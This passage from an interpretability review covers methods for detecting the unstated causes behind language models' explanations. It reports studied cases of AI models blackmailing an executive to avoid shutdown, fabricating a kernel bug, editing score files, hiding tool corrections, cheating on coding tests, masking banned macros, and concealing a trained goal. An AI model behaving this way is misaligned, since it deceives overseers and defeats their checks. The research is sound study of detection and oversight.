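If unfaithful explanations leave a trace in the J-space, researchers might be able to detect them without knowing which cause is missing. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, built a detector called VERITAS to do this. They paired chains of thought that answered the same question, one labelled faithful and the other unfaithful. For each layer and each stage of the reasoning, they calculated the average difference in activations between the faithful and unfaithful chains and found the J-lens vectors that best matched it. They trained a simple classifier on how strongly new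 chains of thought matched those vectors and how the match changed across layers and over time.

Across five datasets, VERITAS averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.749 on Qwen3 and 0.737 on Llama 3.1, compared with 0.655 and 0.644 for the best competing methods. The matching words in faithful examples more often concerned the details of the question and, towards the end, checking the answer, while those in unfaithful examples more often concerned explaining and reporting.

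VERITAS only reads activations, so these patterns may accompany unfaithful reasoning without producing it. Comparing answers to the same question removes some differences in subject matter, but the detector could still be responding to the style of the reasoning or to whether the answer is correct. VERITAS also depends on the J-space, and the Spanish and line-length experiments show that information can affect a model's output without passing through it. To test whether VERITAS can catch such cases, researchers could give it explanations that omit an influence they have already traced outside the J-space.

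## Which unreported causes have been traced inside models?

VERITAS can at best flag an explanation as suspect. To learn which cause the explanation omits, researchers have to trace how the model produced a particular answer, as Lindsey and colleagues did when Claude 3.5 Haiku claimed to have carried a 1.

### The cosine Haiku could not work out

Haiku's false calculation of a cosine is more informative than the addition example because Lindsey and colleagues compared it with two similar problems. In one, Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64. In the attribution graph, the answer came from features for the square root of 64, so Haiku had done the calculation it described. In the other, Haiku had to find the cosine of 23423 and said it had used a calculator. It has no calculator, so that claim could be shown to be false without the graph. The researchers found no sign of a real calculation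 in the graph and think Haiku guessed.

The false calculation needed the same cosine, but this time Haiku worked backwards from the user's suggested answer of 4. In the graph, features for the user's "4" and for the upcoming multiplication by 5 fed a feature for "4 / 5 → 0.8", which fed features for saying "8".

Inhibiting either of those later groups of features made Haiku less likely to begin its cosine value with an 8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Haiku's cosine value changed to fit it. When they varied the suggested answer in the square-root problem, Haiku always gave 8 as the square root of 64, despite some second-guessing. The suggestion therefore altered the calculation only where the graph contained a path from the suggestion.

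The claim that Haiku guessed in the calculator example has less support, because it rests on something missing from a graph that is known to be incomplete. Haiku might, for instance, have used the fact that the cosine of a random number is more likely to be near 1 or −1 than near 0. The graphs also can't show why the model attended to the user's answer. Lindsey and colleagues already had a good idea of what they would find, which an auditor usually doesn't have.

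### Rhymes chosen before the line

A cause can also go unreported because the model had no occasion to mention it. Haiku followed "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The "rabbit" features at the line break affected more than the last word. They also contributed to features for comparisons in the graph for "like". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit".

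Lindsey and colleagues also injected "rabbit" and "green" features into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended in the injected word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Claude Haiku may not have planned ahead in the other poems, or the replacement model may have lacked the right features.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, looked for planning in 23 open-weights models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They took the difference between each model's average activations at the end of first lines with two different rhymes, then steered the model along that difference at a single token. Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model, though less reliably in some of the models that were worst at rhyming.

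A steered model could produce the new rhyme by changing only the last word of the line. Maar and colleagues tested this by removing the last word from each finished second line and having the model fill it in without seeing the first line. For lines written without steering, the models supplied the original rhyme more often than chance. This could be partly because the two lines share a subject, but for lines written with steering, the models supplied the new rhyme about as often, even though the first line was the same. Steering had therefore also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. For example, Gemma 2 9B wrote "bathed in golden light" instead of "where true joy will sing".

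The mechanism differed between models. Steering at the line break, the crucial position in Haiku, had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads accounted for most of the effect. Setting only those heads to their steered outputs reproduced 59% to 93% of the shift towards the new wording across four couplets.

Intervention experiments thus give good evidence of planning in many models. But these experiments compared the plan with the finished line, not with a model's account of how it wrote the line, so they found an unreported cause without showing that a model would misreport it.

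### Evaluation awareness and blackmail

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant. The model reads that an executive who plans to shut it down that day is having an affair. Before the model writes anything, the J-lens lists "leverage" as it reads the emails about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" as it reads about the shutdown. The J-lens also lists "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt.

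The researchers tested whether recognizing that the scenario was artificial affected the model's behavior. They chose 28 words and fragments, such as "scenario", "mock" and "simulation", and removed their J-lens vectors at every position in the layers where the J-space operates. They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. The share of runs in which the model's reasoning stated that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180 runs.

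The unedited model often reported this cause. It typically began its reasoning by calling the situation "clearly a test of my ethics" and then declined, so its report agrees with the mechanism. The ablation added evidence that this recognition affected the model's behavior. The unedited model also declined in the 29% of runs where it didn't mention a test, and the experiment can't show whether unstated recognition contributed to its refusal in those runs.

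Most of the ablated runs also ended without blackmail, usually because the model reasoned that blackmail is wrong whatever its situation. Recognizing the test was therefore not the only thing preventing blackmail. But it may have contributed in more than the 7% of runs that changed, since in other runs either reason alone may have been enough.

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) raises a problem for experiments of this kind. A direction for evaluation awareness may overlap with directions that independently affect safe behaviour, just as steering vectors for various properties overlap with a direction for refusing requests. An edit could then reduce stated awareness and increase blackmail without the first causing the second. Vectors for words like "mock" seem unlikely to overlap much with the refusal direction, but researchers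 could check by removing any overlap and repeating the ablation. They could also ablate unrelated J-lens vectors of similar strength, since the published comparison is with unedited runs.

The written statement that the scenario is a test may also make a model more likely to decline. Putting that statement back into the ablated runs would show how much of the effect comes from the text.

Other experiments suggest that the effect depends on the behaviour. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a later and more capable model, describes an experiment that inhibited directions related to being tested or monitored in an earlier version of the model. This made it modestly more willing to follow harmful system prompts and to help with misuse, but changed its tendencies towards deception, power-seeking and self-preservation little. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports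 that Hua and colleagues also weakened test-specific behaviour by editing activations, and that probes for evaluation awareness can respond to a prompt's format rather than to the awareness itself.

### "Fake" and "panic" in audits of Claude Opus

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic audited it for misbehaviour, and Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to some of the transcripts. In one, the model failed to find a bug in the code of a kernel, the core of an operating system, and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the readout at the comma where the model changed its plan, and "fake" appeared on the verb "add", before the model had written any word suggesting deception. "Fake" remained while the model wavered between fabricating a bug and trying once more to find a real one.

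In another transcript, the readout included "manipulation" and "realistic" when the model edited a score file instead of improving the system as it was supposed to. In another, the readout included "secret" when the model replaced a tool's wrong output with the correct value and didn't mention the change. In an earlier audit, Claude Opus 4.5 received invented search results saying that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The readout included "fake", "injection" and "fraud", and the model's reply left out the results and described made-up research progress instead.

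These are all readouts, and no intervention tested whether they influenced the output. "Fake" might have pushed the model towards fabricating the bug, or it might have been a warning that failed to stop the model. It might also have only described what the model was about to write, since a plan to insert a fake bug has to represent the bug as fake somehow. "Panic" could likewise have prompted the change of course or merely accompanied it. Removing each word's vector just before the decision and resampling what follows would help to distinguish these possibilities.

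An experiment in the Mythos Preview system card shows why it is hard to guess how steering a feature will change a model's behaviour. The model had been searching a running system for credentials, and Anthropic steered a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code". Turning the feature down made the model pursue the task by ordinary means. Turning it up moderately also reduced the search, because the model called the task unsafe and refused. In some other settings, a moderate increase made misconduct more likely before refusals took over. The same feature can apparently make a bad idea more prominent or help to stop it, depending on its strength and the context.

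Anthropic says its interpretability analyses of the later Claude Mythos 5 indicate that, while taking some destructive actions, the model is aware that they are transgressive. Even if so, that awareness does not explain why the model took them.

A readout can also appear before the behaviour it seems to explain. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained on documents about cheating at coding tasks and then with reinforcement learning, during which it learned to cheat. When the model was asked for an ordinary program to check credit-card numbers, its J-lens readout included "fake", "secretly" and "trick" as it began to reply. A comparison model's readout included none of these words. But the words already appeared after the training on documents, before any reinforcement learning. They might reflect an intention to deceive, or only an association between coding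 and cheating learned from the documents.

### A goal that training taught a model to hide

Lindsey and colleagues had better evidence about the model that other researchers had trained to score highly with flawed reward models and penalised for mentioning the flaws. One feature represented the reward models' biases. It was active in all 100 short conversations they tested, but in only 1 of 100 when they removed the conversational format from the same text.

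The researchers then suppressed this feature and several related ones. One supposed bias favoured poems that end with an extra verse about the poem itself. Suppression reduced the chance of such a verse from about 48% to 12%. In another case, the model had listed some law schools and was about to add an irrelevant remark. Without suppression, it urged the user to call the emergency number 911 in 42% of 50 continuations and to vote in 56%. With suppression, the figures were 6% and 0%.

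When asked for the best ingredient for a soup, the model said "chocolate". Suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables", but in the graph, features related to cooking contributed most to "chocolate". Training had apparently rewarded suggesting chocolate so directly that the habit became partly independent of the general goal. The hidden goal was therefore a cause of the answer, but probably not the main one.

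The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the J-lens readout even when this model answered ordinary questions such as 17 times 23, but never appeared in the readout for a version without the hidden goal.

### Desperation without a trace in the text

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes an edit that changed a model's behaviour, sometimes without leaving a sign in what it wrote. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. They recorded the model's activations as it read the stories, and from these derived a direction for each emotion.

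They then gave the model coding tasks with requirements it could meet only by cheating. In one, it had to add up a list of numbers impossibly fast. The direction for "desperate" became more active after each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered a shortcut that worked only on the tests, and fell once the tests passed. Steering towards "desperate" increased cheating, and steering towards "calm" reduced it.

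Steering away from "calm" also increased cheating, but the output contained obvious outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." Steering towards "desperate" increased cheating just as much, and in some cases the reasoning was methodical and showed no emotion. Someone monitoring the text in those cases would have had no reason to suspect anything like desperation.

Because the researchers added this state, the result shows that such a state can influence behavior without leaving a trace, but not how often this happens. The "desperate" direction also rises before the model cheats in unsteered runs, which suggests that the state acts naturally too, but this evidence is correlational. A more direct test would hold the direction at its initial level in unsteered runs and check whether the model cheats less.

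Anthropic found similar effects on blackmail in an early, unreleased version of the model, which attempted it 22% of the time without steering. Steering towards "desperate" raised the rate, and steering towards "calm" lowered it. Moderate steering towards "anger" also increased blackmail, but strong steering led the model to expose the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) disputes the comparison with emotions, partly because these states don't reorganise attention and decision speed as biological emotions do, but this objection doesn't bear on whether the states change behaviour.

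### Race and gender

Race and gender are more familiar hidden causes to people affected by a model's decisions. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature in each of two Gemma 2 models that helped predict whether a hospital patient was Black. It was active on "African American", but also on mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds and imprisonment.

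Researchers asked two models whether each of 500 patients was at risk of becoming belligerent. Turning the feature up raised the share of "Yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Turning up features for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger one. A keyword search of the models' explanations found none that gave race as a factor. One explanation cited the patient's stress and anxiety and a psychiatric medication.

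The size of the effect is weak evidence about ordinary use, because Ahsan and Wallace chose the steering strength partly to produce many "Yes" answers. The prompt also told the models to begin by stating the patient's race, so race appeared in their output, though not among the reasons they gave. The written label may have influenced the answer along with the steered activation. Testing the models with the label written but without steering would separate the two influences.

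Removing the feature gives better evidence that the models normally use it. When the smaller model invented patients with cocaine abuse, 88% were Black, compared with 46% after the researchers removed the feature. Removing it was less successful at reducing bias on more realistic medical tasks.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) studied hiring by changing the race or gender that a CV suggested while keeping the qualifications the same. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet recommended interviews 10% to 11% more often for Black and female candidates. Its decision flipped on 63 CVs, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender for any of those CVs. Some flips may have been due to chance, as in hint tests, but chance would not account for the overall difference.

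For the internal test they used open-weights models from Google and Mistral, which also favoured Black candidates by up to 11 percentage points. For race and for gender, they found a direction u of length 1 that separated the two groups, and the midpoint b between the groups' average positions along it. They then replaced every activation v with

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u.

For example, if one group averaged 3 along u and the other averaged 1, the edit would set every activation to 2 along u. The bias fell to less than 2.5 points in every setting, and usually to less than 1. The directions came from a separate set of artificial examples, but they also worked on real CVs, even when the only clue to race was a college affiliation. In settings without bias, the edit changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8%, so it had not simply disrupted the decisions.

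This is strong evidence that internal information about race and gender affected the open models' decisions. The two results fit together well, but the 63 explanations that did not mention race or gender came from Claude, whose activations Karvonen and Marks did not edit.

The table lists what each model wrote alongside the internal evidence.

| Case and model | What the model wrote | What researchers found inside | Intervention |
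|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku | It carried the 1 | Two parallel routes and no carry | Suppressing features changed the last digit |
| Cosine with a suggested answer, Claude 3.5 Haiku | A forward calculation | A path working backwards from the user's answer | Inhibiting the path moved the model away from 0.8 |
| Cosine without a suggestion, Claude 3.5 Haiku | It used a calculator | No sign of a calculation | None |
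| Rhyming couplets, Claude 3.5 Haiku and 23 open-weights models | The line, with no account of a plan | Candidate words or rhymes before the line began | Edits changed the rhyme and the words before it |
| Blackmail test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Often that the scenario was a test | J-lens words such as "fake" and "fictional" | Removing them raised blackmail from 0 to 13 of 180 runs |
| Invented bug, Claude Opus 4.6 | It presented the bug as real | "Panic" and "fake" in the J-lens readout | None |
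| Hidden goal, a specially trained Claude model | No mention of the goal, after training penalised it | Features for reward-model biases in every conversation tested | Suppressing them sharply reduced several of the odd behaviours |
| Impossible coding tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sometimes calm, methodical reasoning | A rising "desperate" direction | Steering towards it increased cheating |
| Risk of belligerence, two Gemma 2 models | Reasons that left out race | A feature for Black patients | Turning it up raised "Yes" answers by 51 and 80 points |
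| Hiring, Claude 4 Sonnet | Reasons that left out race and gender | Not examined | Only the CV changed, which flipped 63 decisions |
| Hiring, open-weights Gemma and Mistral models | Interview decisions | Directions for race and gender | Neutralising them removed most of the bias |

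## Can another model translate internal states into reliable words?

In most of these cases, researchers already had some idea of what to look for. The J-lens works without one, but it returns single words, and someone who reads "panic" and "fake" still has to guess how they fit together. Researchers built activation verbalizers to describe an activation in whole sentences. A language model writes these sentences, however, and it can write convincing accounts of things that never happened.

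### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a verbalizer that answers questions about a model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) built oracles by fine-tuning copies of the models they wanted to study. A researcher records activations from the target model, adds them to the oracle's residual stream at placeholder tokens, and asks a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" They trained the oracles on about a million examples with known answers. Some examples concerned the target model's instructions, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and others asked for the words just before or after the recorded activations.

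A harder test is whether an oracle can find information that the text doesn't contain. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 invented people, then recorded activations while each model processed only a person's name. When asked about details such as the person's favourite food, the oracles for three open-weights models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for untrained copies. An oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku was right 35% of the time. The oracles therefore extracted some information from the activations, but they had not learned to express uncertainty, so they often guessed.

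A question can also suggest its own answer. If a researcher asks whether the target model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle may answer yes just because the idea is plausible. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes another problem, text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs the original text and bases its answer on that.

### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the question. A natural language autoencoder consists of a verbalizer and a reconstructor, both made from copies of the target model. It works as follows:

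1. Run the target model on a text and record the activation h at one layer, usually about two thirds of the way through the network.
2. Insert h into the verbalizer in place of the numbers that normally represent a token. The verbalizer writes four or five short passages describing it.
3. Give only those passages to the reconstructor, which has just the layers up to the one that h came from. It produces an estimate ĥ of the original activation.
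4. Measure the squared distance between h and ĥ.

Training makes the average of this distance as small as possible:

loss = E‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a more accurate reconstruction. To report how well the pair works, the researchers compare its error with the error from always guessing the average activation h̄:

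variance explained = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

For example, if guessing the average gave an error of 0.5 and the autoencoder gave an error of 0.15, the variance explained would be 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. A perfect reconstruction would score 1. Anthropic's autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The loss does not require descriptions to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the verbalizer's text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore gave both parts a warm start. They showed Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asked what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the guesses. After this step alone, the reconstructions explained 30% to 40% of the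 variance in the activations. During reinforcement learning, a penalty kept the verbalizer's writing close to this style.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness". The verbalizer learned to describe internal states from Claude's guesses, which were based on the text and made without seeing any activations.

### From description to test

During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and told it to use a code tool, which they had rigged to return 492. Opus answered 491 without mentioning that the tool had returned a different number. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and was looking back at that answer. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model misreported the tool's result. Fraser-Taliente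 and colleagues took this to mean that the model had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive.

They checked the first part of this explanation with an attribution graph. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and the final answer drew more strongly on this precomputed answer than on the tool's output. The graph didn't use the verbalizer, so it is independent support for the precomputed answer. But the graph only estimates influence, and the researchers don't report editing the features. A direct test would be to suppress the features for 91 and see whether Opus then reports 492.

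In the odd-number experiment, the researchers made an edit. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus always gave an odd number without the formula, but with it almost always gave an even number, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward. As in a hint test, comparing the prompts shows that the formula changed the answer. The verbalizer wrote that even numbers were rewarded and that the request might be an alignment test, which suggested how the formula had this effect.

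To test this, the researchers took descriptions of the activation at the end of the formula and changed "reward" to "penalty" throughout. If R is the reconstructor, z the original description and z′ the edited one, then the difference between the two reconstructions is

v = R(z′) − R(z).

They averaged v over five descriptions and used the average to steer the model at that one token. The model gave odd answers more often than when they steered it with a random vector, and every answer was still a number.

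The researchers had already used the same method on the couplet about the carrot, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and related words to match. Opus then ended the poem with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. But that edit contained the new rhyme, so it might simply have made the model more likely to say the word. The odd-number edit changed only the evaluation of even numbers in the description, which makes that explanation less likely.

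Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see the result as evidence that the description captured a belief the model held before it chose a number. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, agree that the state affects the choice but not that it is a belief. A representation of the instructions, or a tendency towards a certain output, would respond to the same edit. Their objection is fair, but the experiment still found an internal cause that the model hadn't mentioned.

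Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn that whether Opus gives an even number depends on the size of the reward, small details of the prompt and even the numerical details of the forward pass. The behaviour did not seem to replicate on Anthropic's public interface. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how Opus responds to rewards in general.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview discusses a more worrying case from the model's training. The task ruled out macros, which are small programs embedded in a document, but the model used one and added a variable called "No_macro_used", set to "True". akulakov's *claude mythos preview hides its reasoning* quotes the verbalizer's description of this as a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics". The model's own output contained nothing like that description.

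The researchers read this description but report no test of it. The variable's false name is suspicious by itself, but if the verbalizer recovered that name and the ban on macros from the activation, it could have guessed there was a trick, just as a human reader would. To test the description, the researchers could edit the trick and the grader out of it, steer with the difference, and see whether the model still adds the variable.

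### Measuring evaluation awareness

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the verbalizer to look for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. In one run of the blackmail scenario, the model declined without mentioning a test, but a description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". To measure this more widely, they picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had the verbalizer describe the activation at each one. They flagged the transcript if a second model judged that at least one of the 50 descriptions showed awareness of a test.

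They couldn't observe whether the model really believed it was in a test, so they changed three things that should affect such a belief:

- **The source of the transcript.** They compared 16 evaluations with ordinary use. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. They also flagged 2 of 50 control transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, both of them conversations about designing evaluations.
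- **The model's activations.** They steered the model towards or away from a direction for being tested. On all six evaluations they sampled, flags became more or less common as predicted.
- **The realism of the prompt.** They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests. Flags became less common or stayed equally common on all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

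The published rates make it possible to work out what one flag is worth. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives a rate of 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems. The best comparison is with the Claude Code transcripts, since both involve programming. A flag is

0.26 / 0.04 = 6.5

times as common on SWE-bench as in the controls. Suppose that half of a collection of transcripts come from SWE-bench and the rest from ordinary use of Claude Code. The odds that a flagged transcript comes from SWE-bench are then 6.5 to 1, which is a probability of 87%. If only 1 in 100 transcripts comes from SWE-bench, the odds are 6.5 to 99, or about 6%. The absence of a flag tells a researcher little, because 74% of SWE-bench transcripts have none either.

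The ratio of 6.5 is also very rough. With only 50 controls, the true rate of flags in ordinary use of Claude Code could plausibly be from 0.5% to 14%, so the ratio could be anywhere from 2 to 50. In ordinary conversations on claude.ai, the rate was below 1%, which gives a ratio of more than 26, but those conversations differ from programming problems in many other ways.

This calculation shows how well a flag separates tests from ordinary use, but not what the model believed. SWE-bench problems have a recognisable format, and some descriptions mentioned the benchmark by name. The activation might represent only that format, and the verbalizer might add the idea of a test from its own knowledge. Šekrst and Geld argue that all three manipulations leave this possibility open, because a state that tracked only how artificial a prompt looked would respond in the same way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues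 themselves warn that a rate of 20% does not mean the model thinks there is a 20% chance it is being tested.

Because one flagged description out of 50 is enough to flag a transcript, small differences per description also become large differences per transcript. If the grader flagged each description independently 0.6% of the time, it would flag 26% of transcripts (1 − 0.994⁵⁰ ≈ 0.26).

The method can also miss a model's awareness that it is being tested. In the blackmail scenario, it flagged fewer transcripts than the model's written reasoning did, partly because few of the 50 randomly chosen tokens fell near the written remark. But even the descriptions of tokens next to such a remark did not mention a test. The study also didn't examine whether recognising a test changed the model's behaviour, whereas the experiment that removed J-lens words from the blackmail scenario did.

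### False descriptions that reconstruct well

Researchers can easily check what a verbalizer claims about the input text, and many of these claims are false. For the carrot couplet, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. For ordinary texts, about 64% of the Opus 4.6 verbalizer's claims about the general theme were correct, compared with 28% of its claims about particular people and things, and 24% of its claims about details. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstructions improved.

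Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise trusting themes over details and giving more weight to claims that recur. When they had the verbalizer describe the activation at each of the last ten tokens of a text, claims that appeared at several tokens were more likely to be true. Repetition helps filter out random errors, but neighbouring activations contain much of the same information and the same verbalizer describes them all, so it can also repeat a mistake.

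Šekrst and Geld explain why a description that allows better reconstruction is not necessarily more accurate. They imagine a state described as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to identify the activation from the mention of those words alone. The reconstruction might then be just as good if the second part of the description were replaced with a claim that the model was estimating the reader's social class.

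Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested this on a released verbalizer for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weights model. Dingeto changed one specific claim in a description at a time and checked whether the reconstruction got worse. It did for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. This is a lower bound on the share of claims that matter, because the test easily misses those that matter a little, but the reconstruction evidently depended far more on the description's general gist than on its specific claims.

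In another experiment in 2026, researchers told Claude to write false statements about each text. They used these statements for the warm start of autoencoders for the same Qwen model, then continued the training as usual. The resulting autoencoders explained 0.68 of the variance, compared with 0.70 for one that started from ordinary guesses. Yet a grader judged that only 0.7% of their claims fitted the text. The ordinary autoencoder's share was also low, at 7.6%, down from 21% before reinforcement learning.

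The false guesses still usually included the correct last word of the text, which may be enough to reconstruct much of the activation. An autoencoder trained only on the part of each guess that described the end of the text reached 0.67. The false claims may also have helped, if they varied with the text in a way the reconstructor could learn.

Training removes some kinds of falsehood. When the researchers added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every guess, it disappeared within the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The sentence was always the same, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor tell one activation from another. A false claim that changes with the activation could still help the reconstructor do this.

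The Opus verbalizer is much more accurate than either Qwen verbalizer, so the problem may be less severe in large models. But its variance explained was 0.61, lower than both, which is further evidence that this score does not measure truth.

Verbalizers could also use a private code, in which the reconstructor interprets words differently from a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. None of these changes made the reconstructions much worse, so most of the information seems to be in the words' ordinary meaning. However, Dingeto found such codes in small artificial settings, where the reconstructor relied on false words that had much less effect on a separately trained reconstructor.

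### Reading an activation or guessing

Even an accurate description may reveal nothing about the target model's internals. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested two older verbalization methods on questions such as which currency a country uses. The better method averaged 0.64 using activations, but Llama 3.1 8B got the same average when given only the original text and the question. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore no evidence that a verbalizer reads internal states.

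Li and colleagues also trained models on facts about invented people. Verbalizers that hadn't been trained on these facts never recovered them from the activations of a target model that had. When the researchers instead trained only the verbalizer on the facts, it gave the invented answers 12% to 50% of the time. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, but none can have come from the target model, which had never learned the facts.

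These experiments did not include natural language autoencoders, which did better in a later test. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied models trained to conceal a secret word. They had a verbalizer describe the difference between each model's activations and those of the original model it came from. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models. The verbalizer could not have worked out which word a particular model was hiding from general knowledge.

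Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, make text inversion an explicit part of their method. One model reconstructs the source text from an activation, and a separate model then answers questions about the reconstruction. Researchers can inspect the reconstruction, which makes errors easier to find. But the answers describe the target model's input more than what the model did with it.

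Verbalizers have been least reliable at recovering reasoning within a single forward pass. In a 2026 experiment, researchers made open-weights models answer school competition problems at once and had verbalizers describe the last activation before the answer. On the 123 easiest problems, Gemma 3 27B gave 45 correct answers:

| Gemma's answer | What the description contained | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
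| Correct | The answer, perhaps among other numbers | 84% |
| Correct | The answer, clearly singled out | 42% |
| Correct | Something like a chain of reasoning | 16% |
| Wrong | The answer, perhaps among other numbers | 47% |
| Wrong | A hint of a mistake that might explain it | 6% |

The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write imitation descriptions from the problem statements alone. The best of ten imitations produced as good a reconstruction as the real description. Even the descriptions that seemed to contain reasoning could therefore be guesses based on a recovered version of the problem. There may also have been little reasoning to find, since Gemma solved only 15% of the full set of problems.

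The test closest to the question of unreported causes is Sood's, in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*. Sood gave two small open-weights models survey questions with and without some pressure towards one answer, such as a claim that most people had chosen it. A simple classifier then made predictions from the words in the verbalizer's descriptions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored at least 0.98 for the model's answer and at least 0.81 for the direction of the pressure. It scored only 0.58 to 0.60 for whether the pressure had changed the answer, and the answer alone predicted this about as well.

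Probes on the same activations scored higher, at 0.68 when the pressure was a person's stated opinion and 0.86 when it was the supposed majority view. The descriptions had therefore left out information that the activations contained, although the probes had the advantage of being trained on that exact question. Descriptions scored 0.83 to 0.92 on another set of questions, but Sood thinks that set was easier because it had only 32 distinct claims and the pressure worked much more often.

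Sood also added a sentence to each description saying that the pressure had changed the answer. The sentence helped the reconstructor no more when it was true than when it was false. Training may therefore do little to reward the verbalizer for reporting whether an influence had an effect. This is a serious limitation when looking for causes. If a description mentions both the user's opinion and the model's answer, a reader may easily assume that one led to the other.

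### Why a description is another report

Anthropic mainly addresses these problems by using verbalizers to suggest explanations and then looking for independent evidence. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to a message in English. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply, and even before the message mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to suspect that the training data contained prompts translated into English but paired with replies in the original language, and they found such data. The data is a likely structuring cause of the behaviour, though confirming this would require retraining the model without it.

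Šekrst and Geld object that independent evidence is missing where verbalizers would be most useful. If a model has a hidden goal or recognises a test, nobody has a record of its true state to compare with the description. Researchers can still test whether a state affects behaviour by editing the state. But editing can't settle whether "belief" or "trick" is the right name for it, and on that point the objection is correct.

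Šekrst and Geld also propose a practical check, based on the method from the odd-number experiment. A researcher edits only the part of a description about what the state does. If the reconstruction stays the same, its accuracy is not evidence for that part. If the reconstruction changes, the researcher can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether it behaves as the description implies. Until that test is done, Šekrst and Geld would label the claim about what the state does a hypothesis and report it separately from the part that identifies the activation.

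Researchers turned to internal methods because they couldn't rely on models' reports about themselves, but a translated activation is also a report. The verbalizer is in much the same position as the observers in Nisbett and Bellows's experiment, who explained other people's judgements from a general idea of what influences people. It has better evidence, since it receives the activation, but it learned to describe activations from another model's guesses. In the choice blindness experiments, only a separate record of the original choice allowed researchers to tell that people were explaining choices they hadn't made. The nearest equivalent for checking a verbalizer's account of a cause is to intervene on the target model.

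## Can different causal accounts fit the same network?

A successful intervention supports the account that predicted its result, but it may support other accounts equally well. This matters most when researchers claim to know a model's whole procedure. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, showed that certain features affected Haiku's sums, but they also described an algorithm for addition, with two parallel routes and no carry.

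### Matching an algorithm to a network

The main theory for testing such claims is causal abstraction. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, turned it into a method with three steps:

1. Write down an algorithm that might explain the network's behaviour.
2. Choose a mapping, which says which activations hold the value of each variable in the algorithm.
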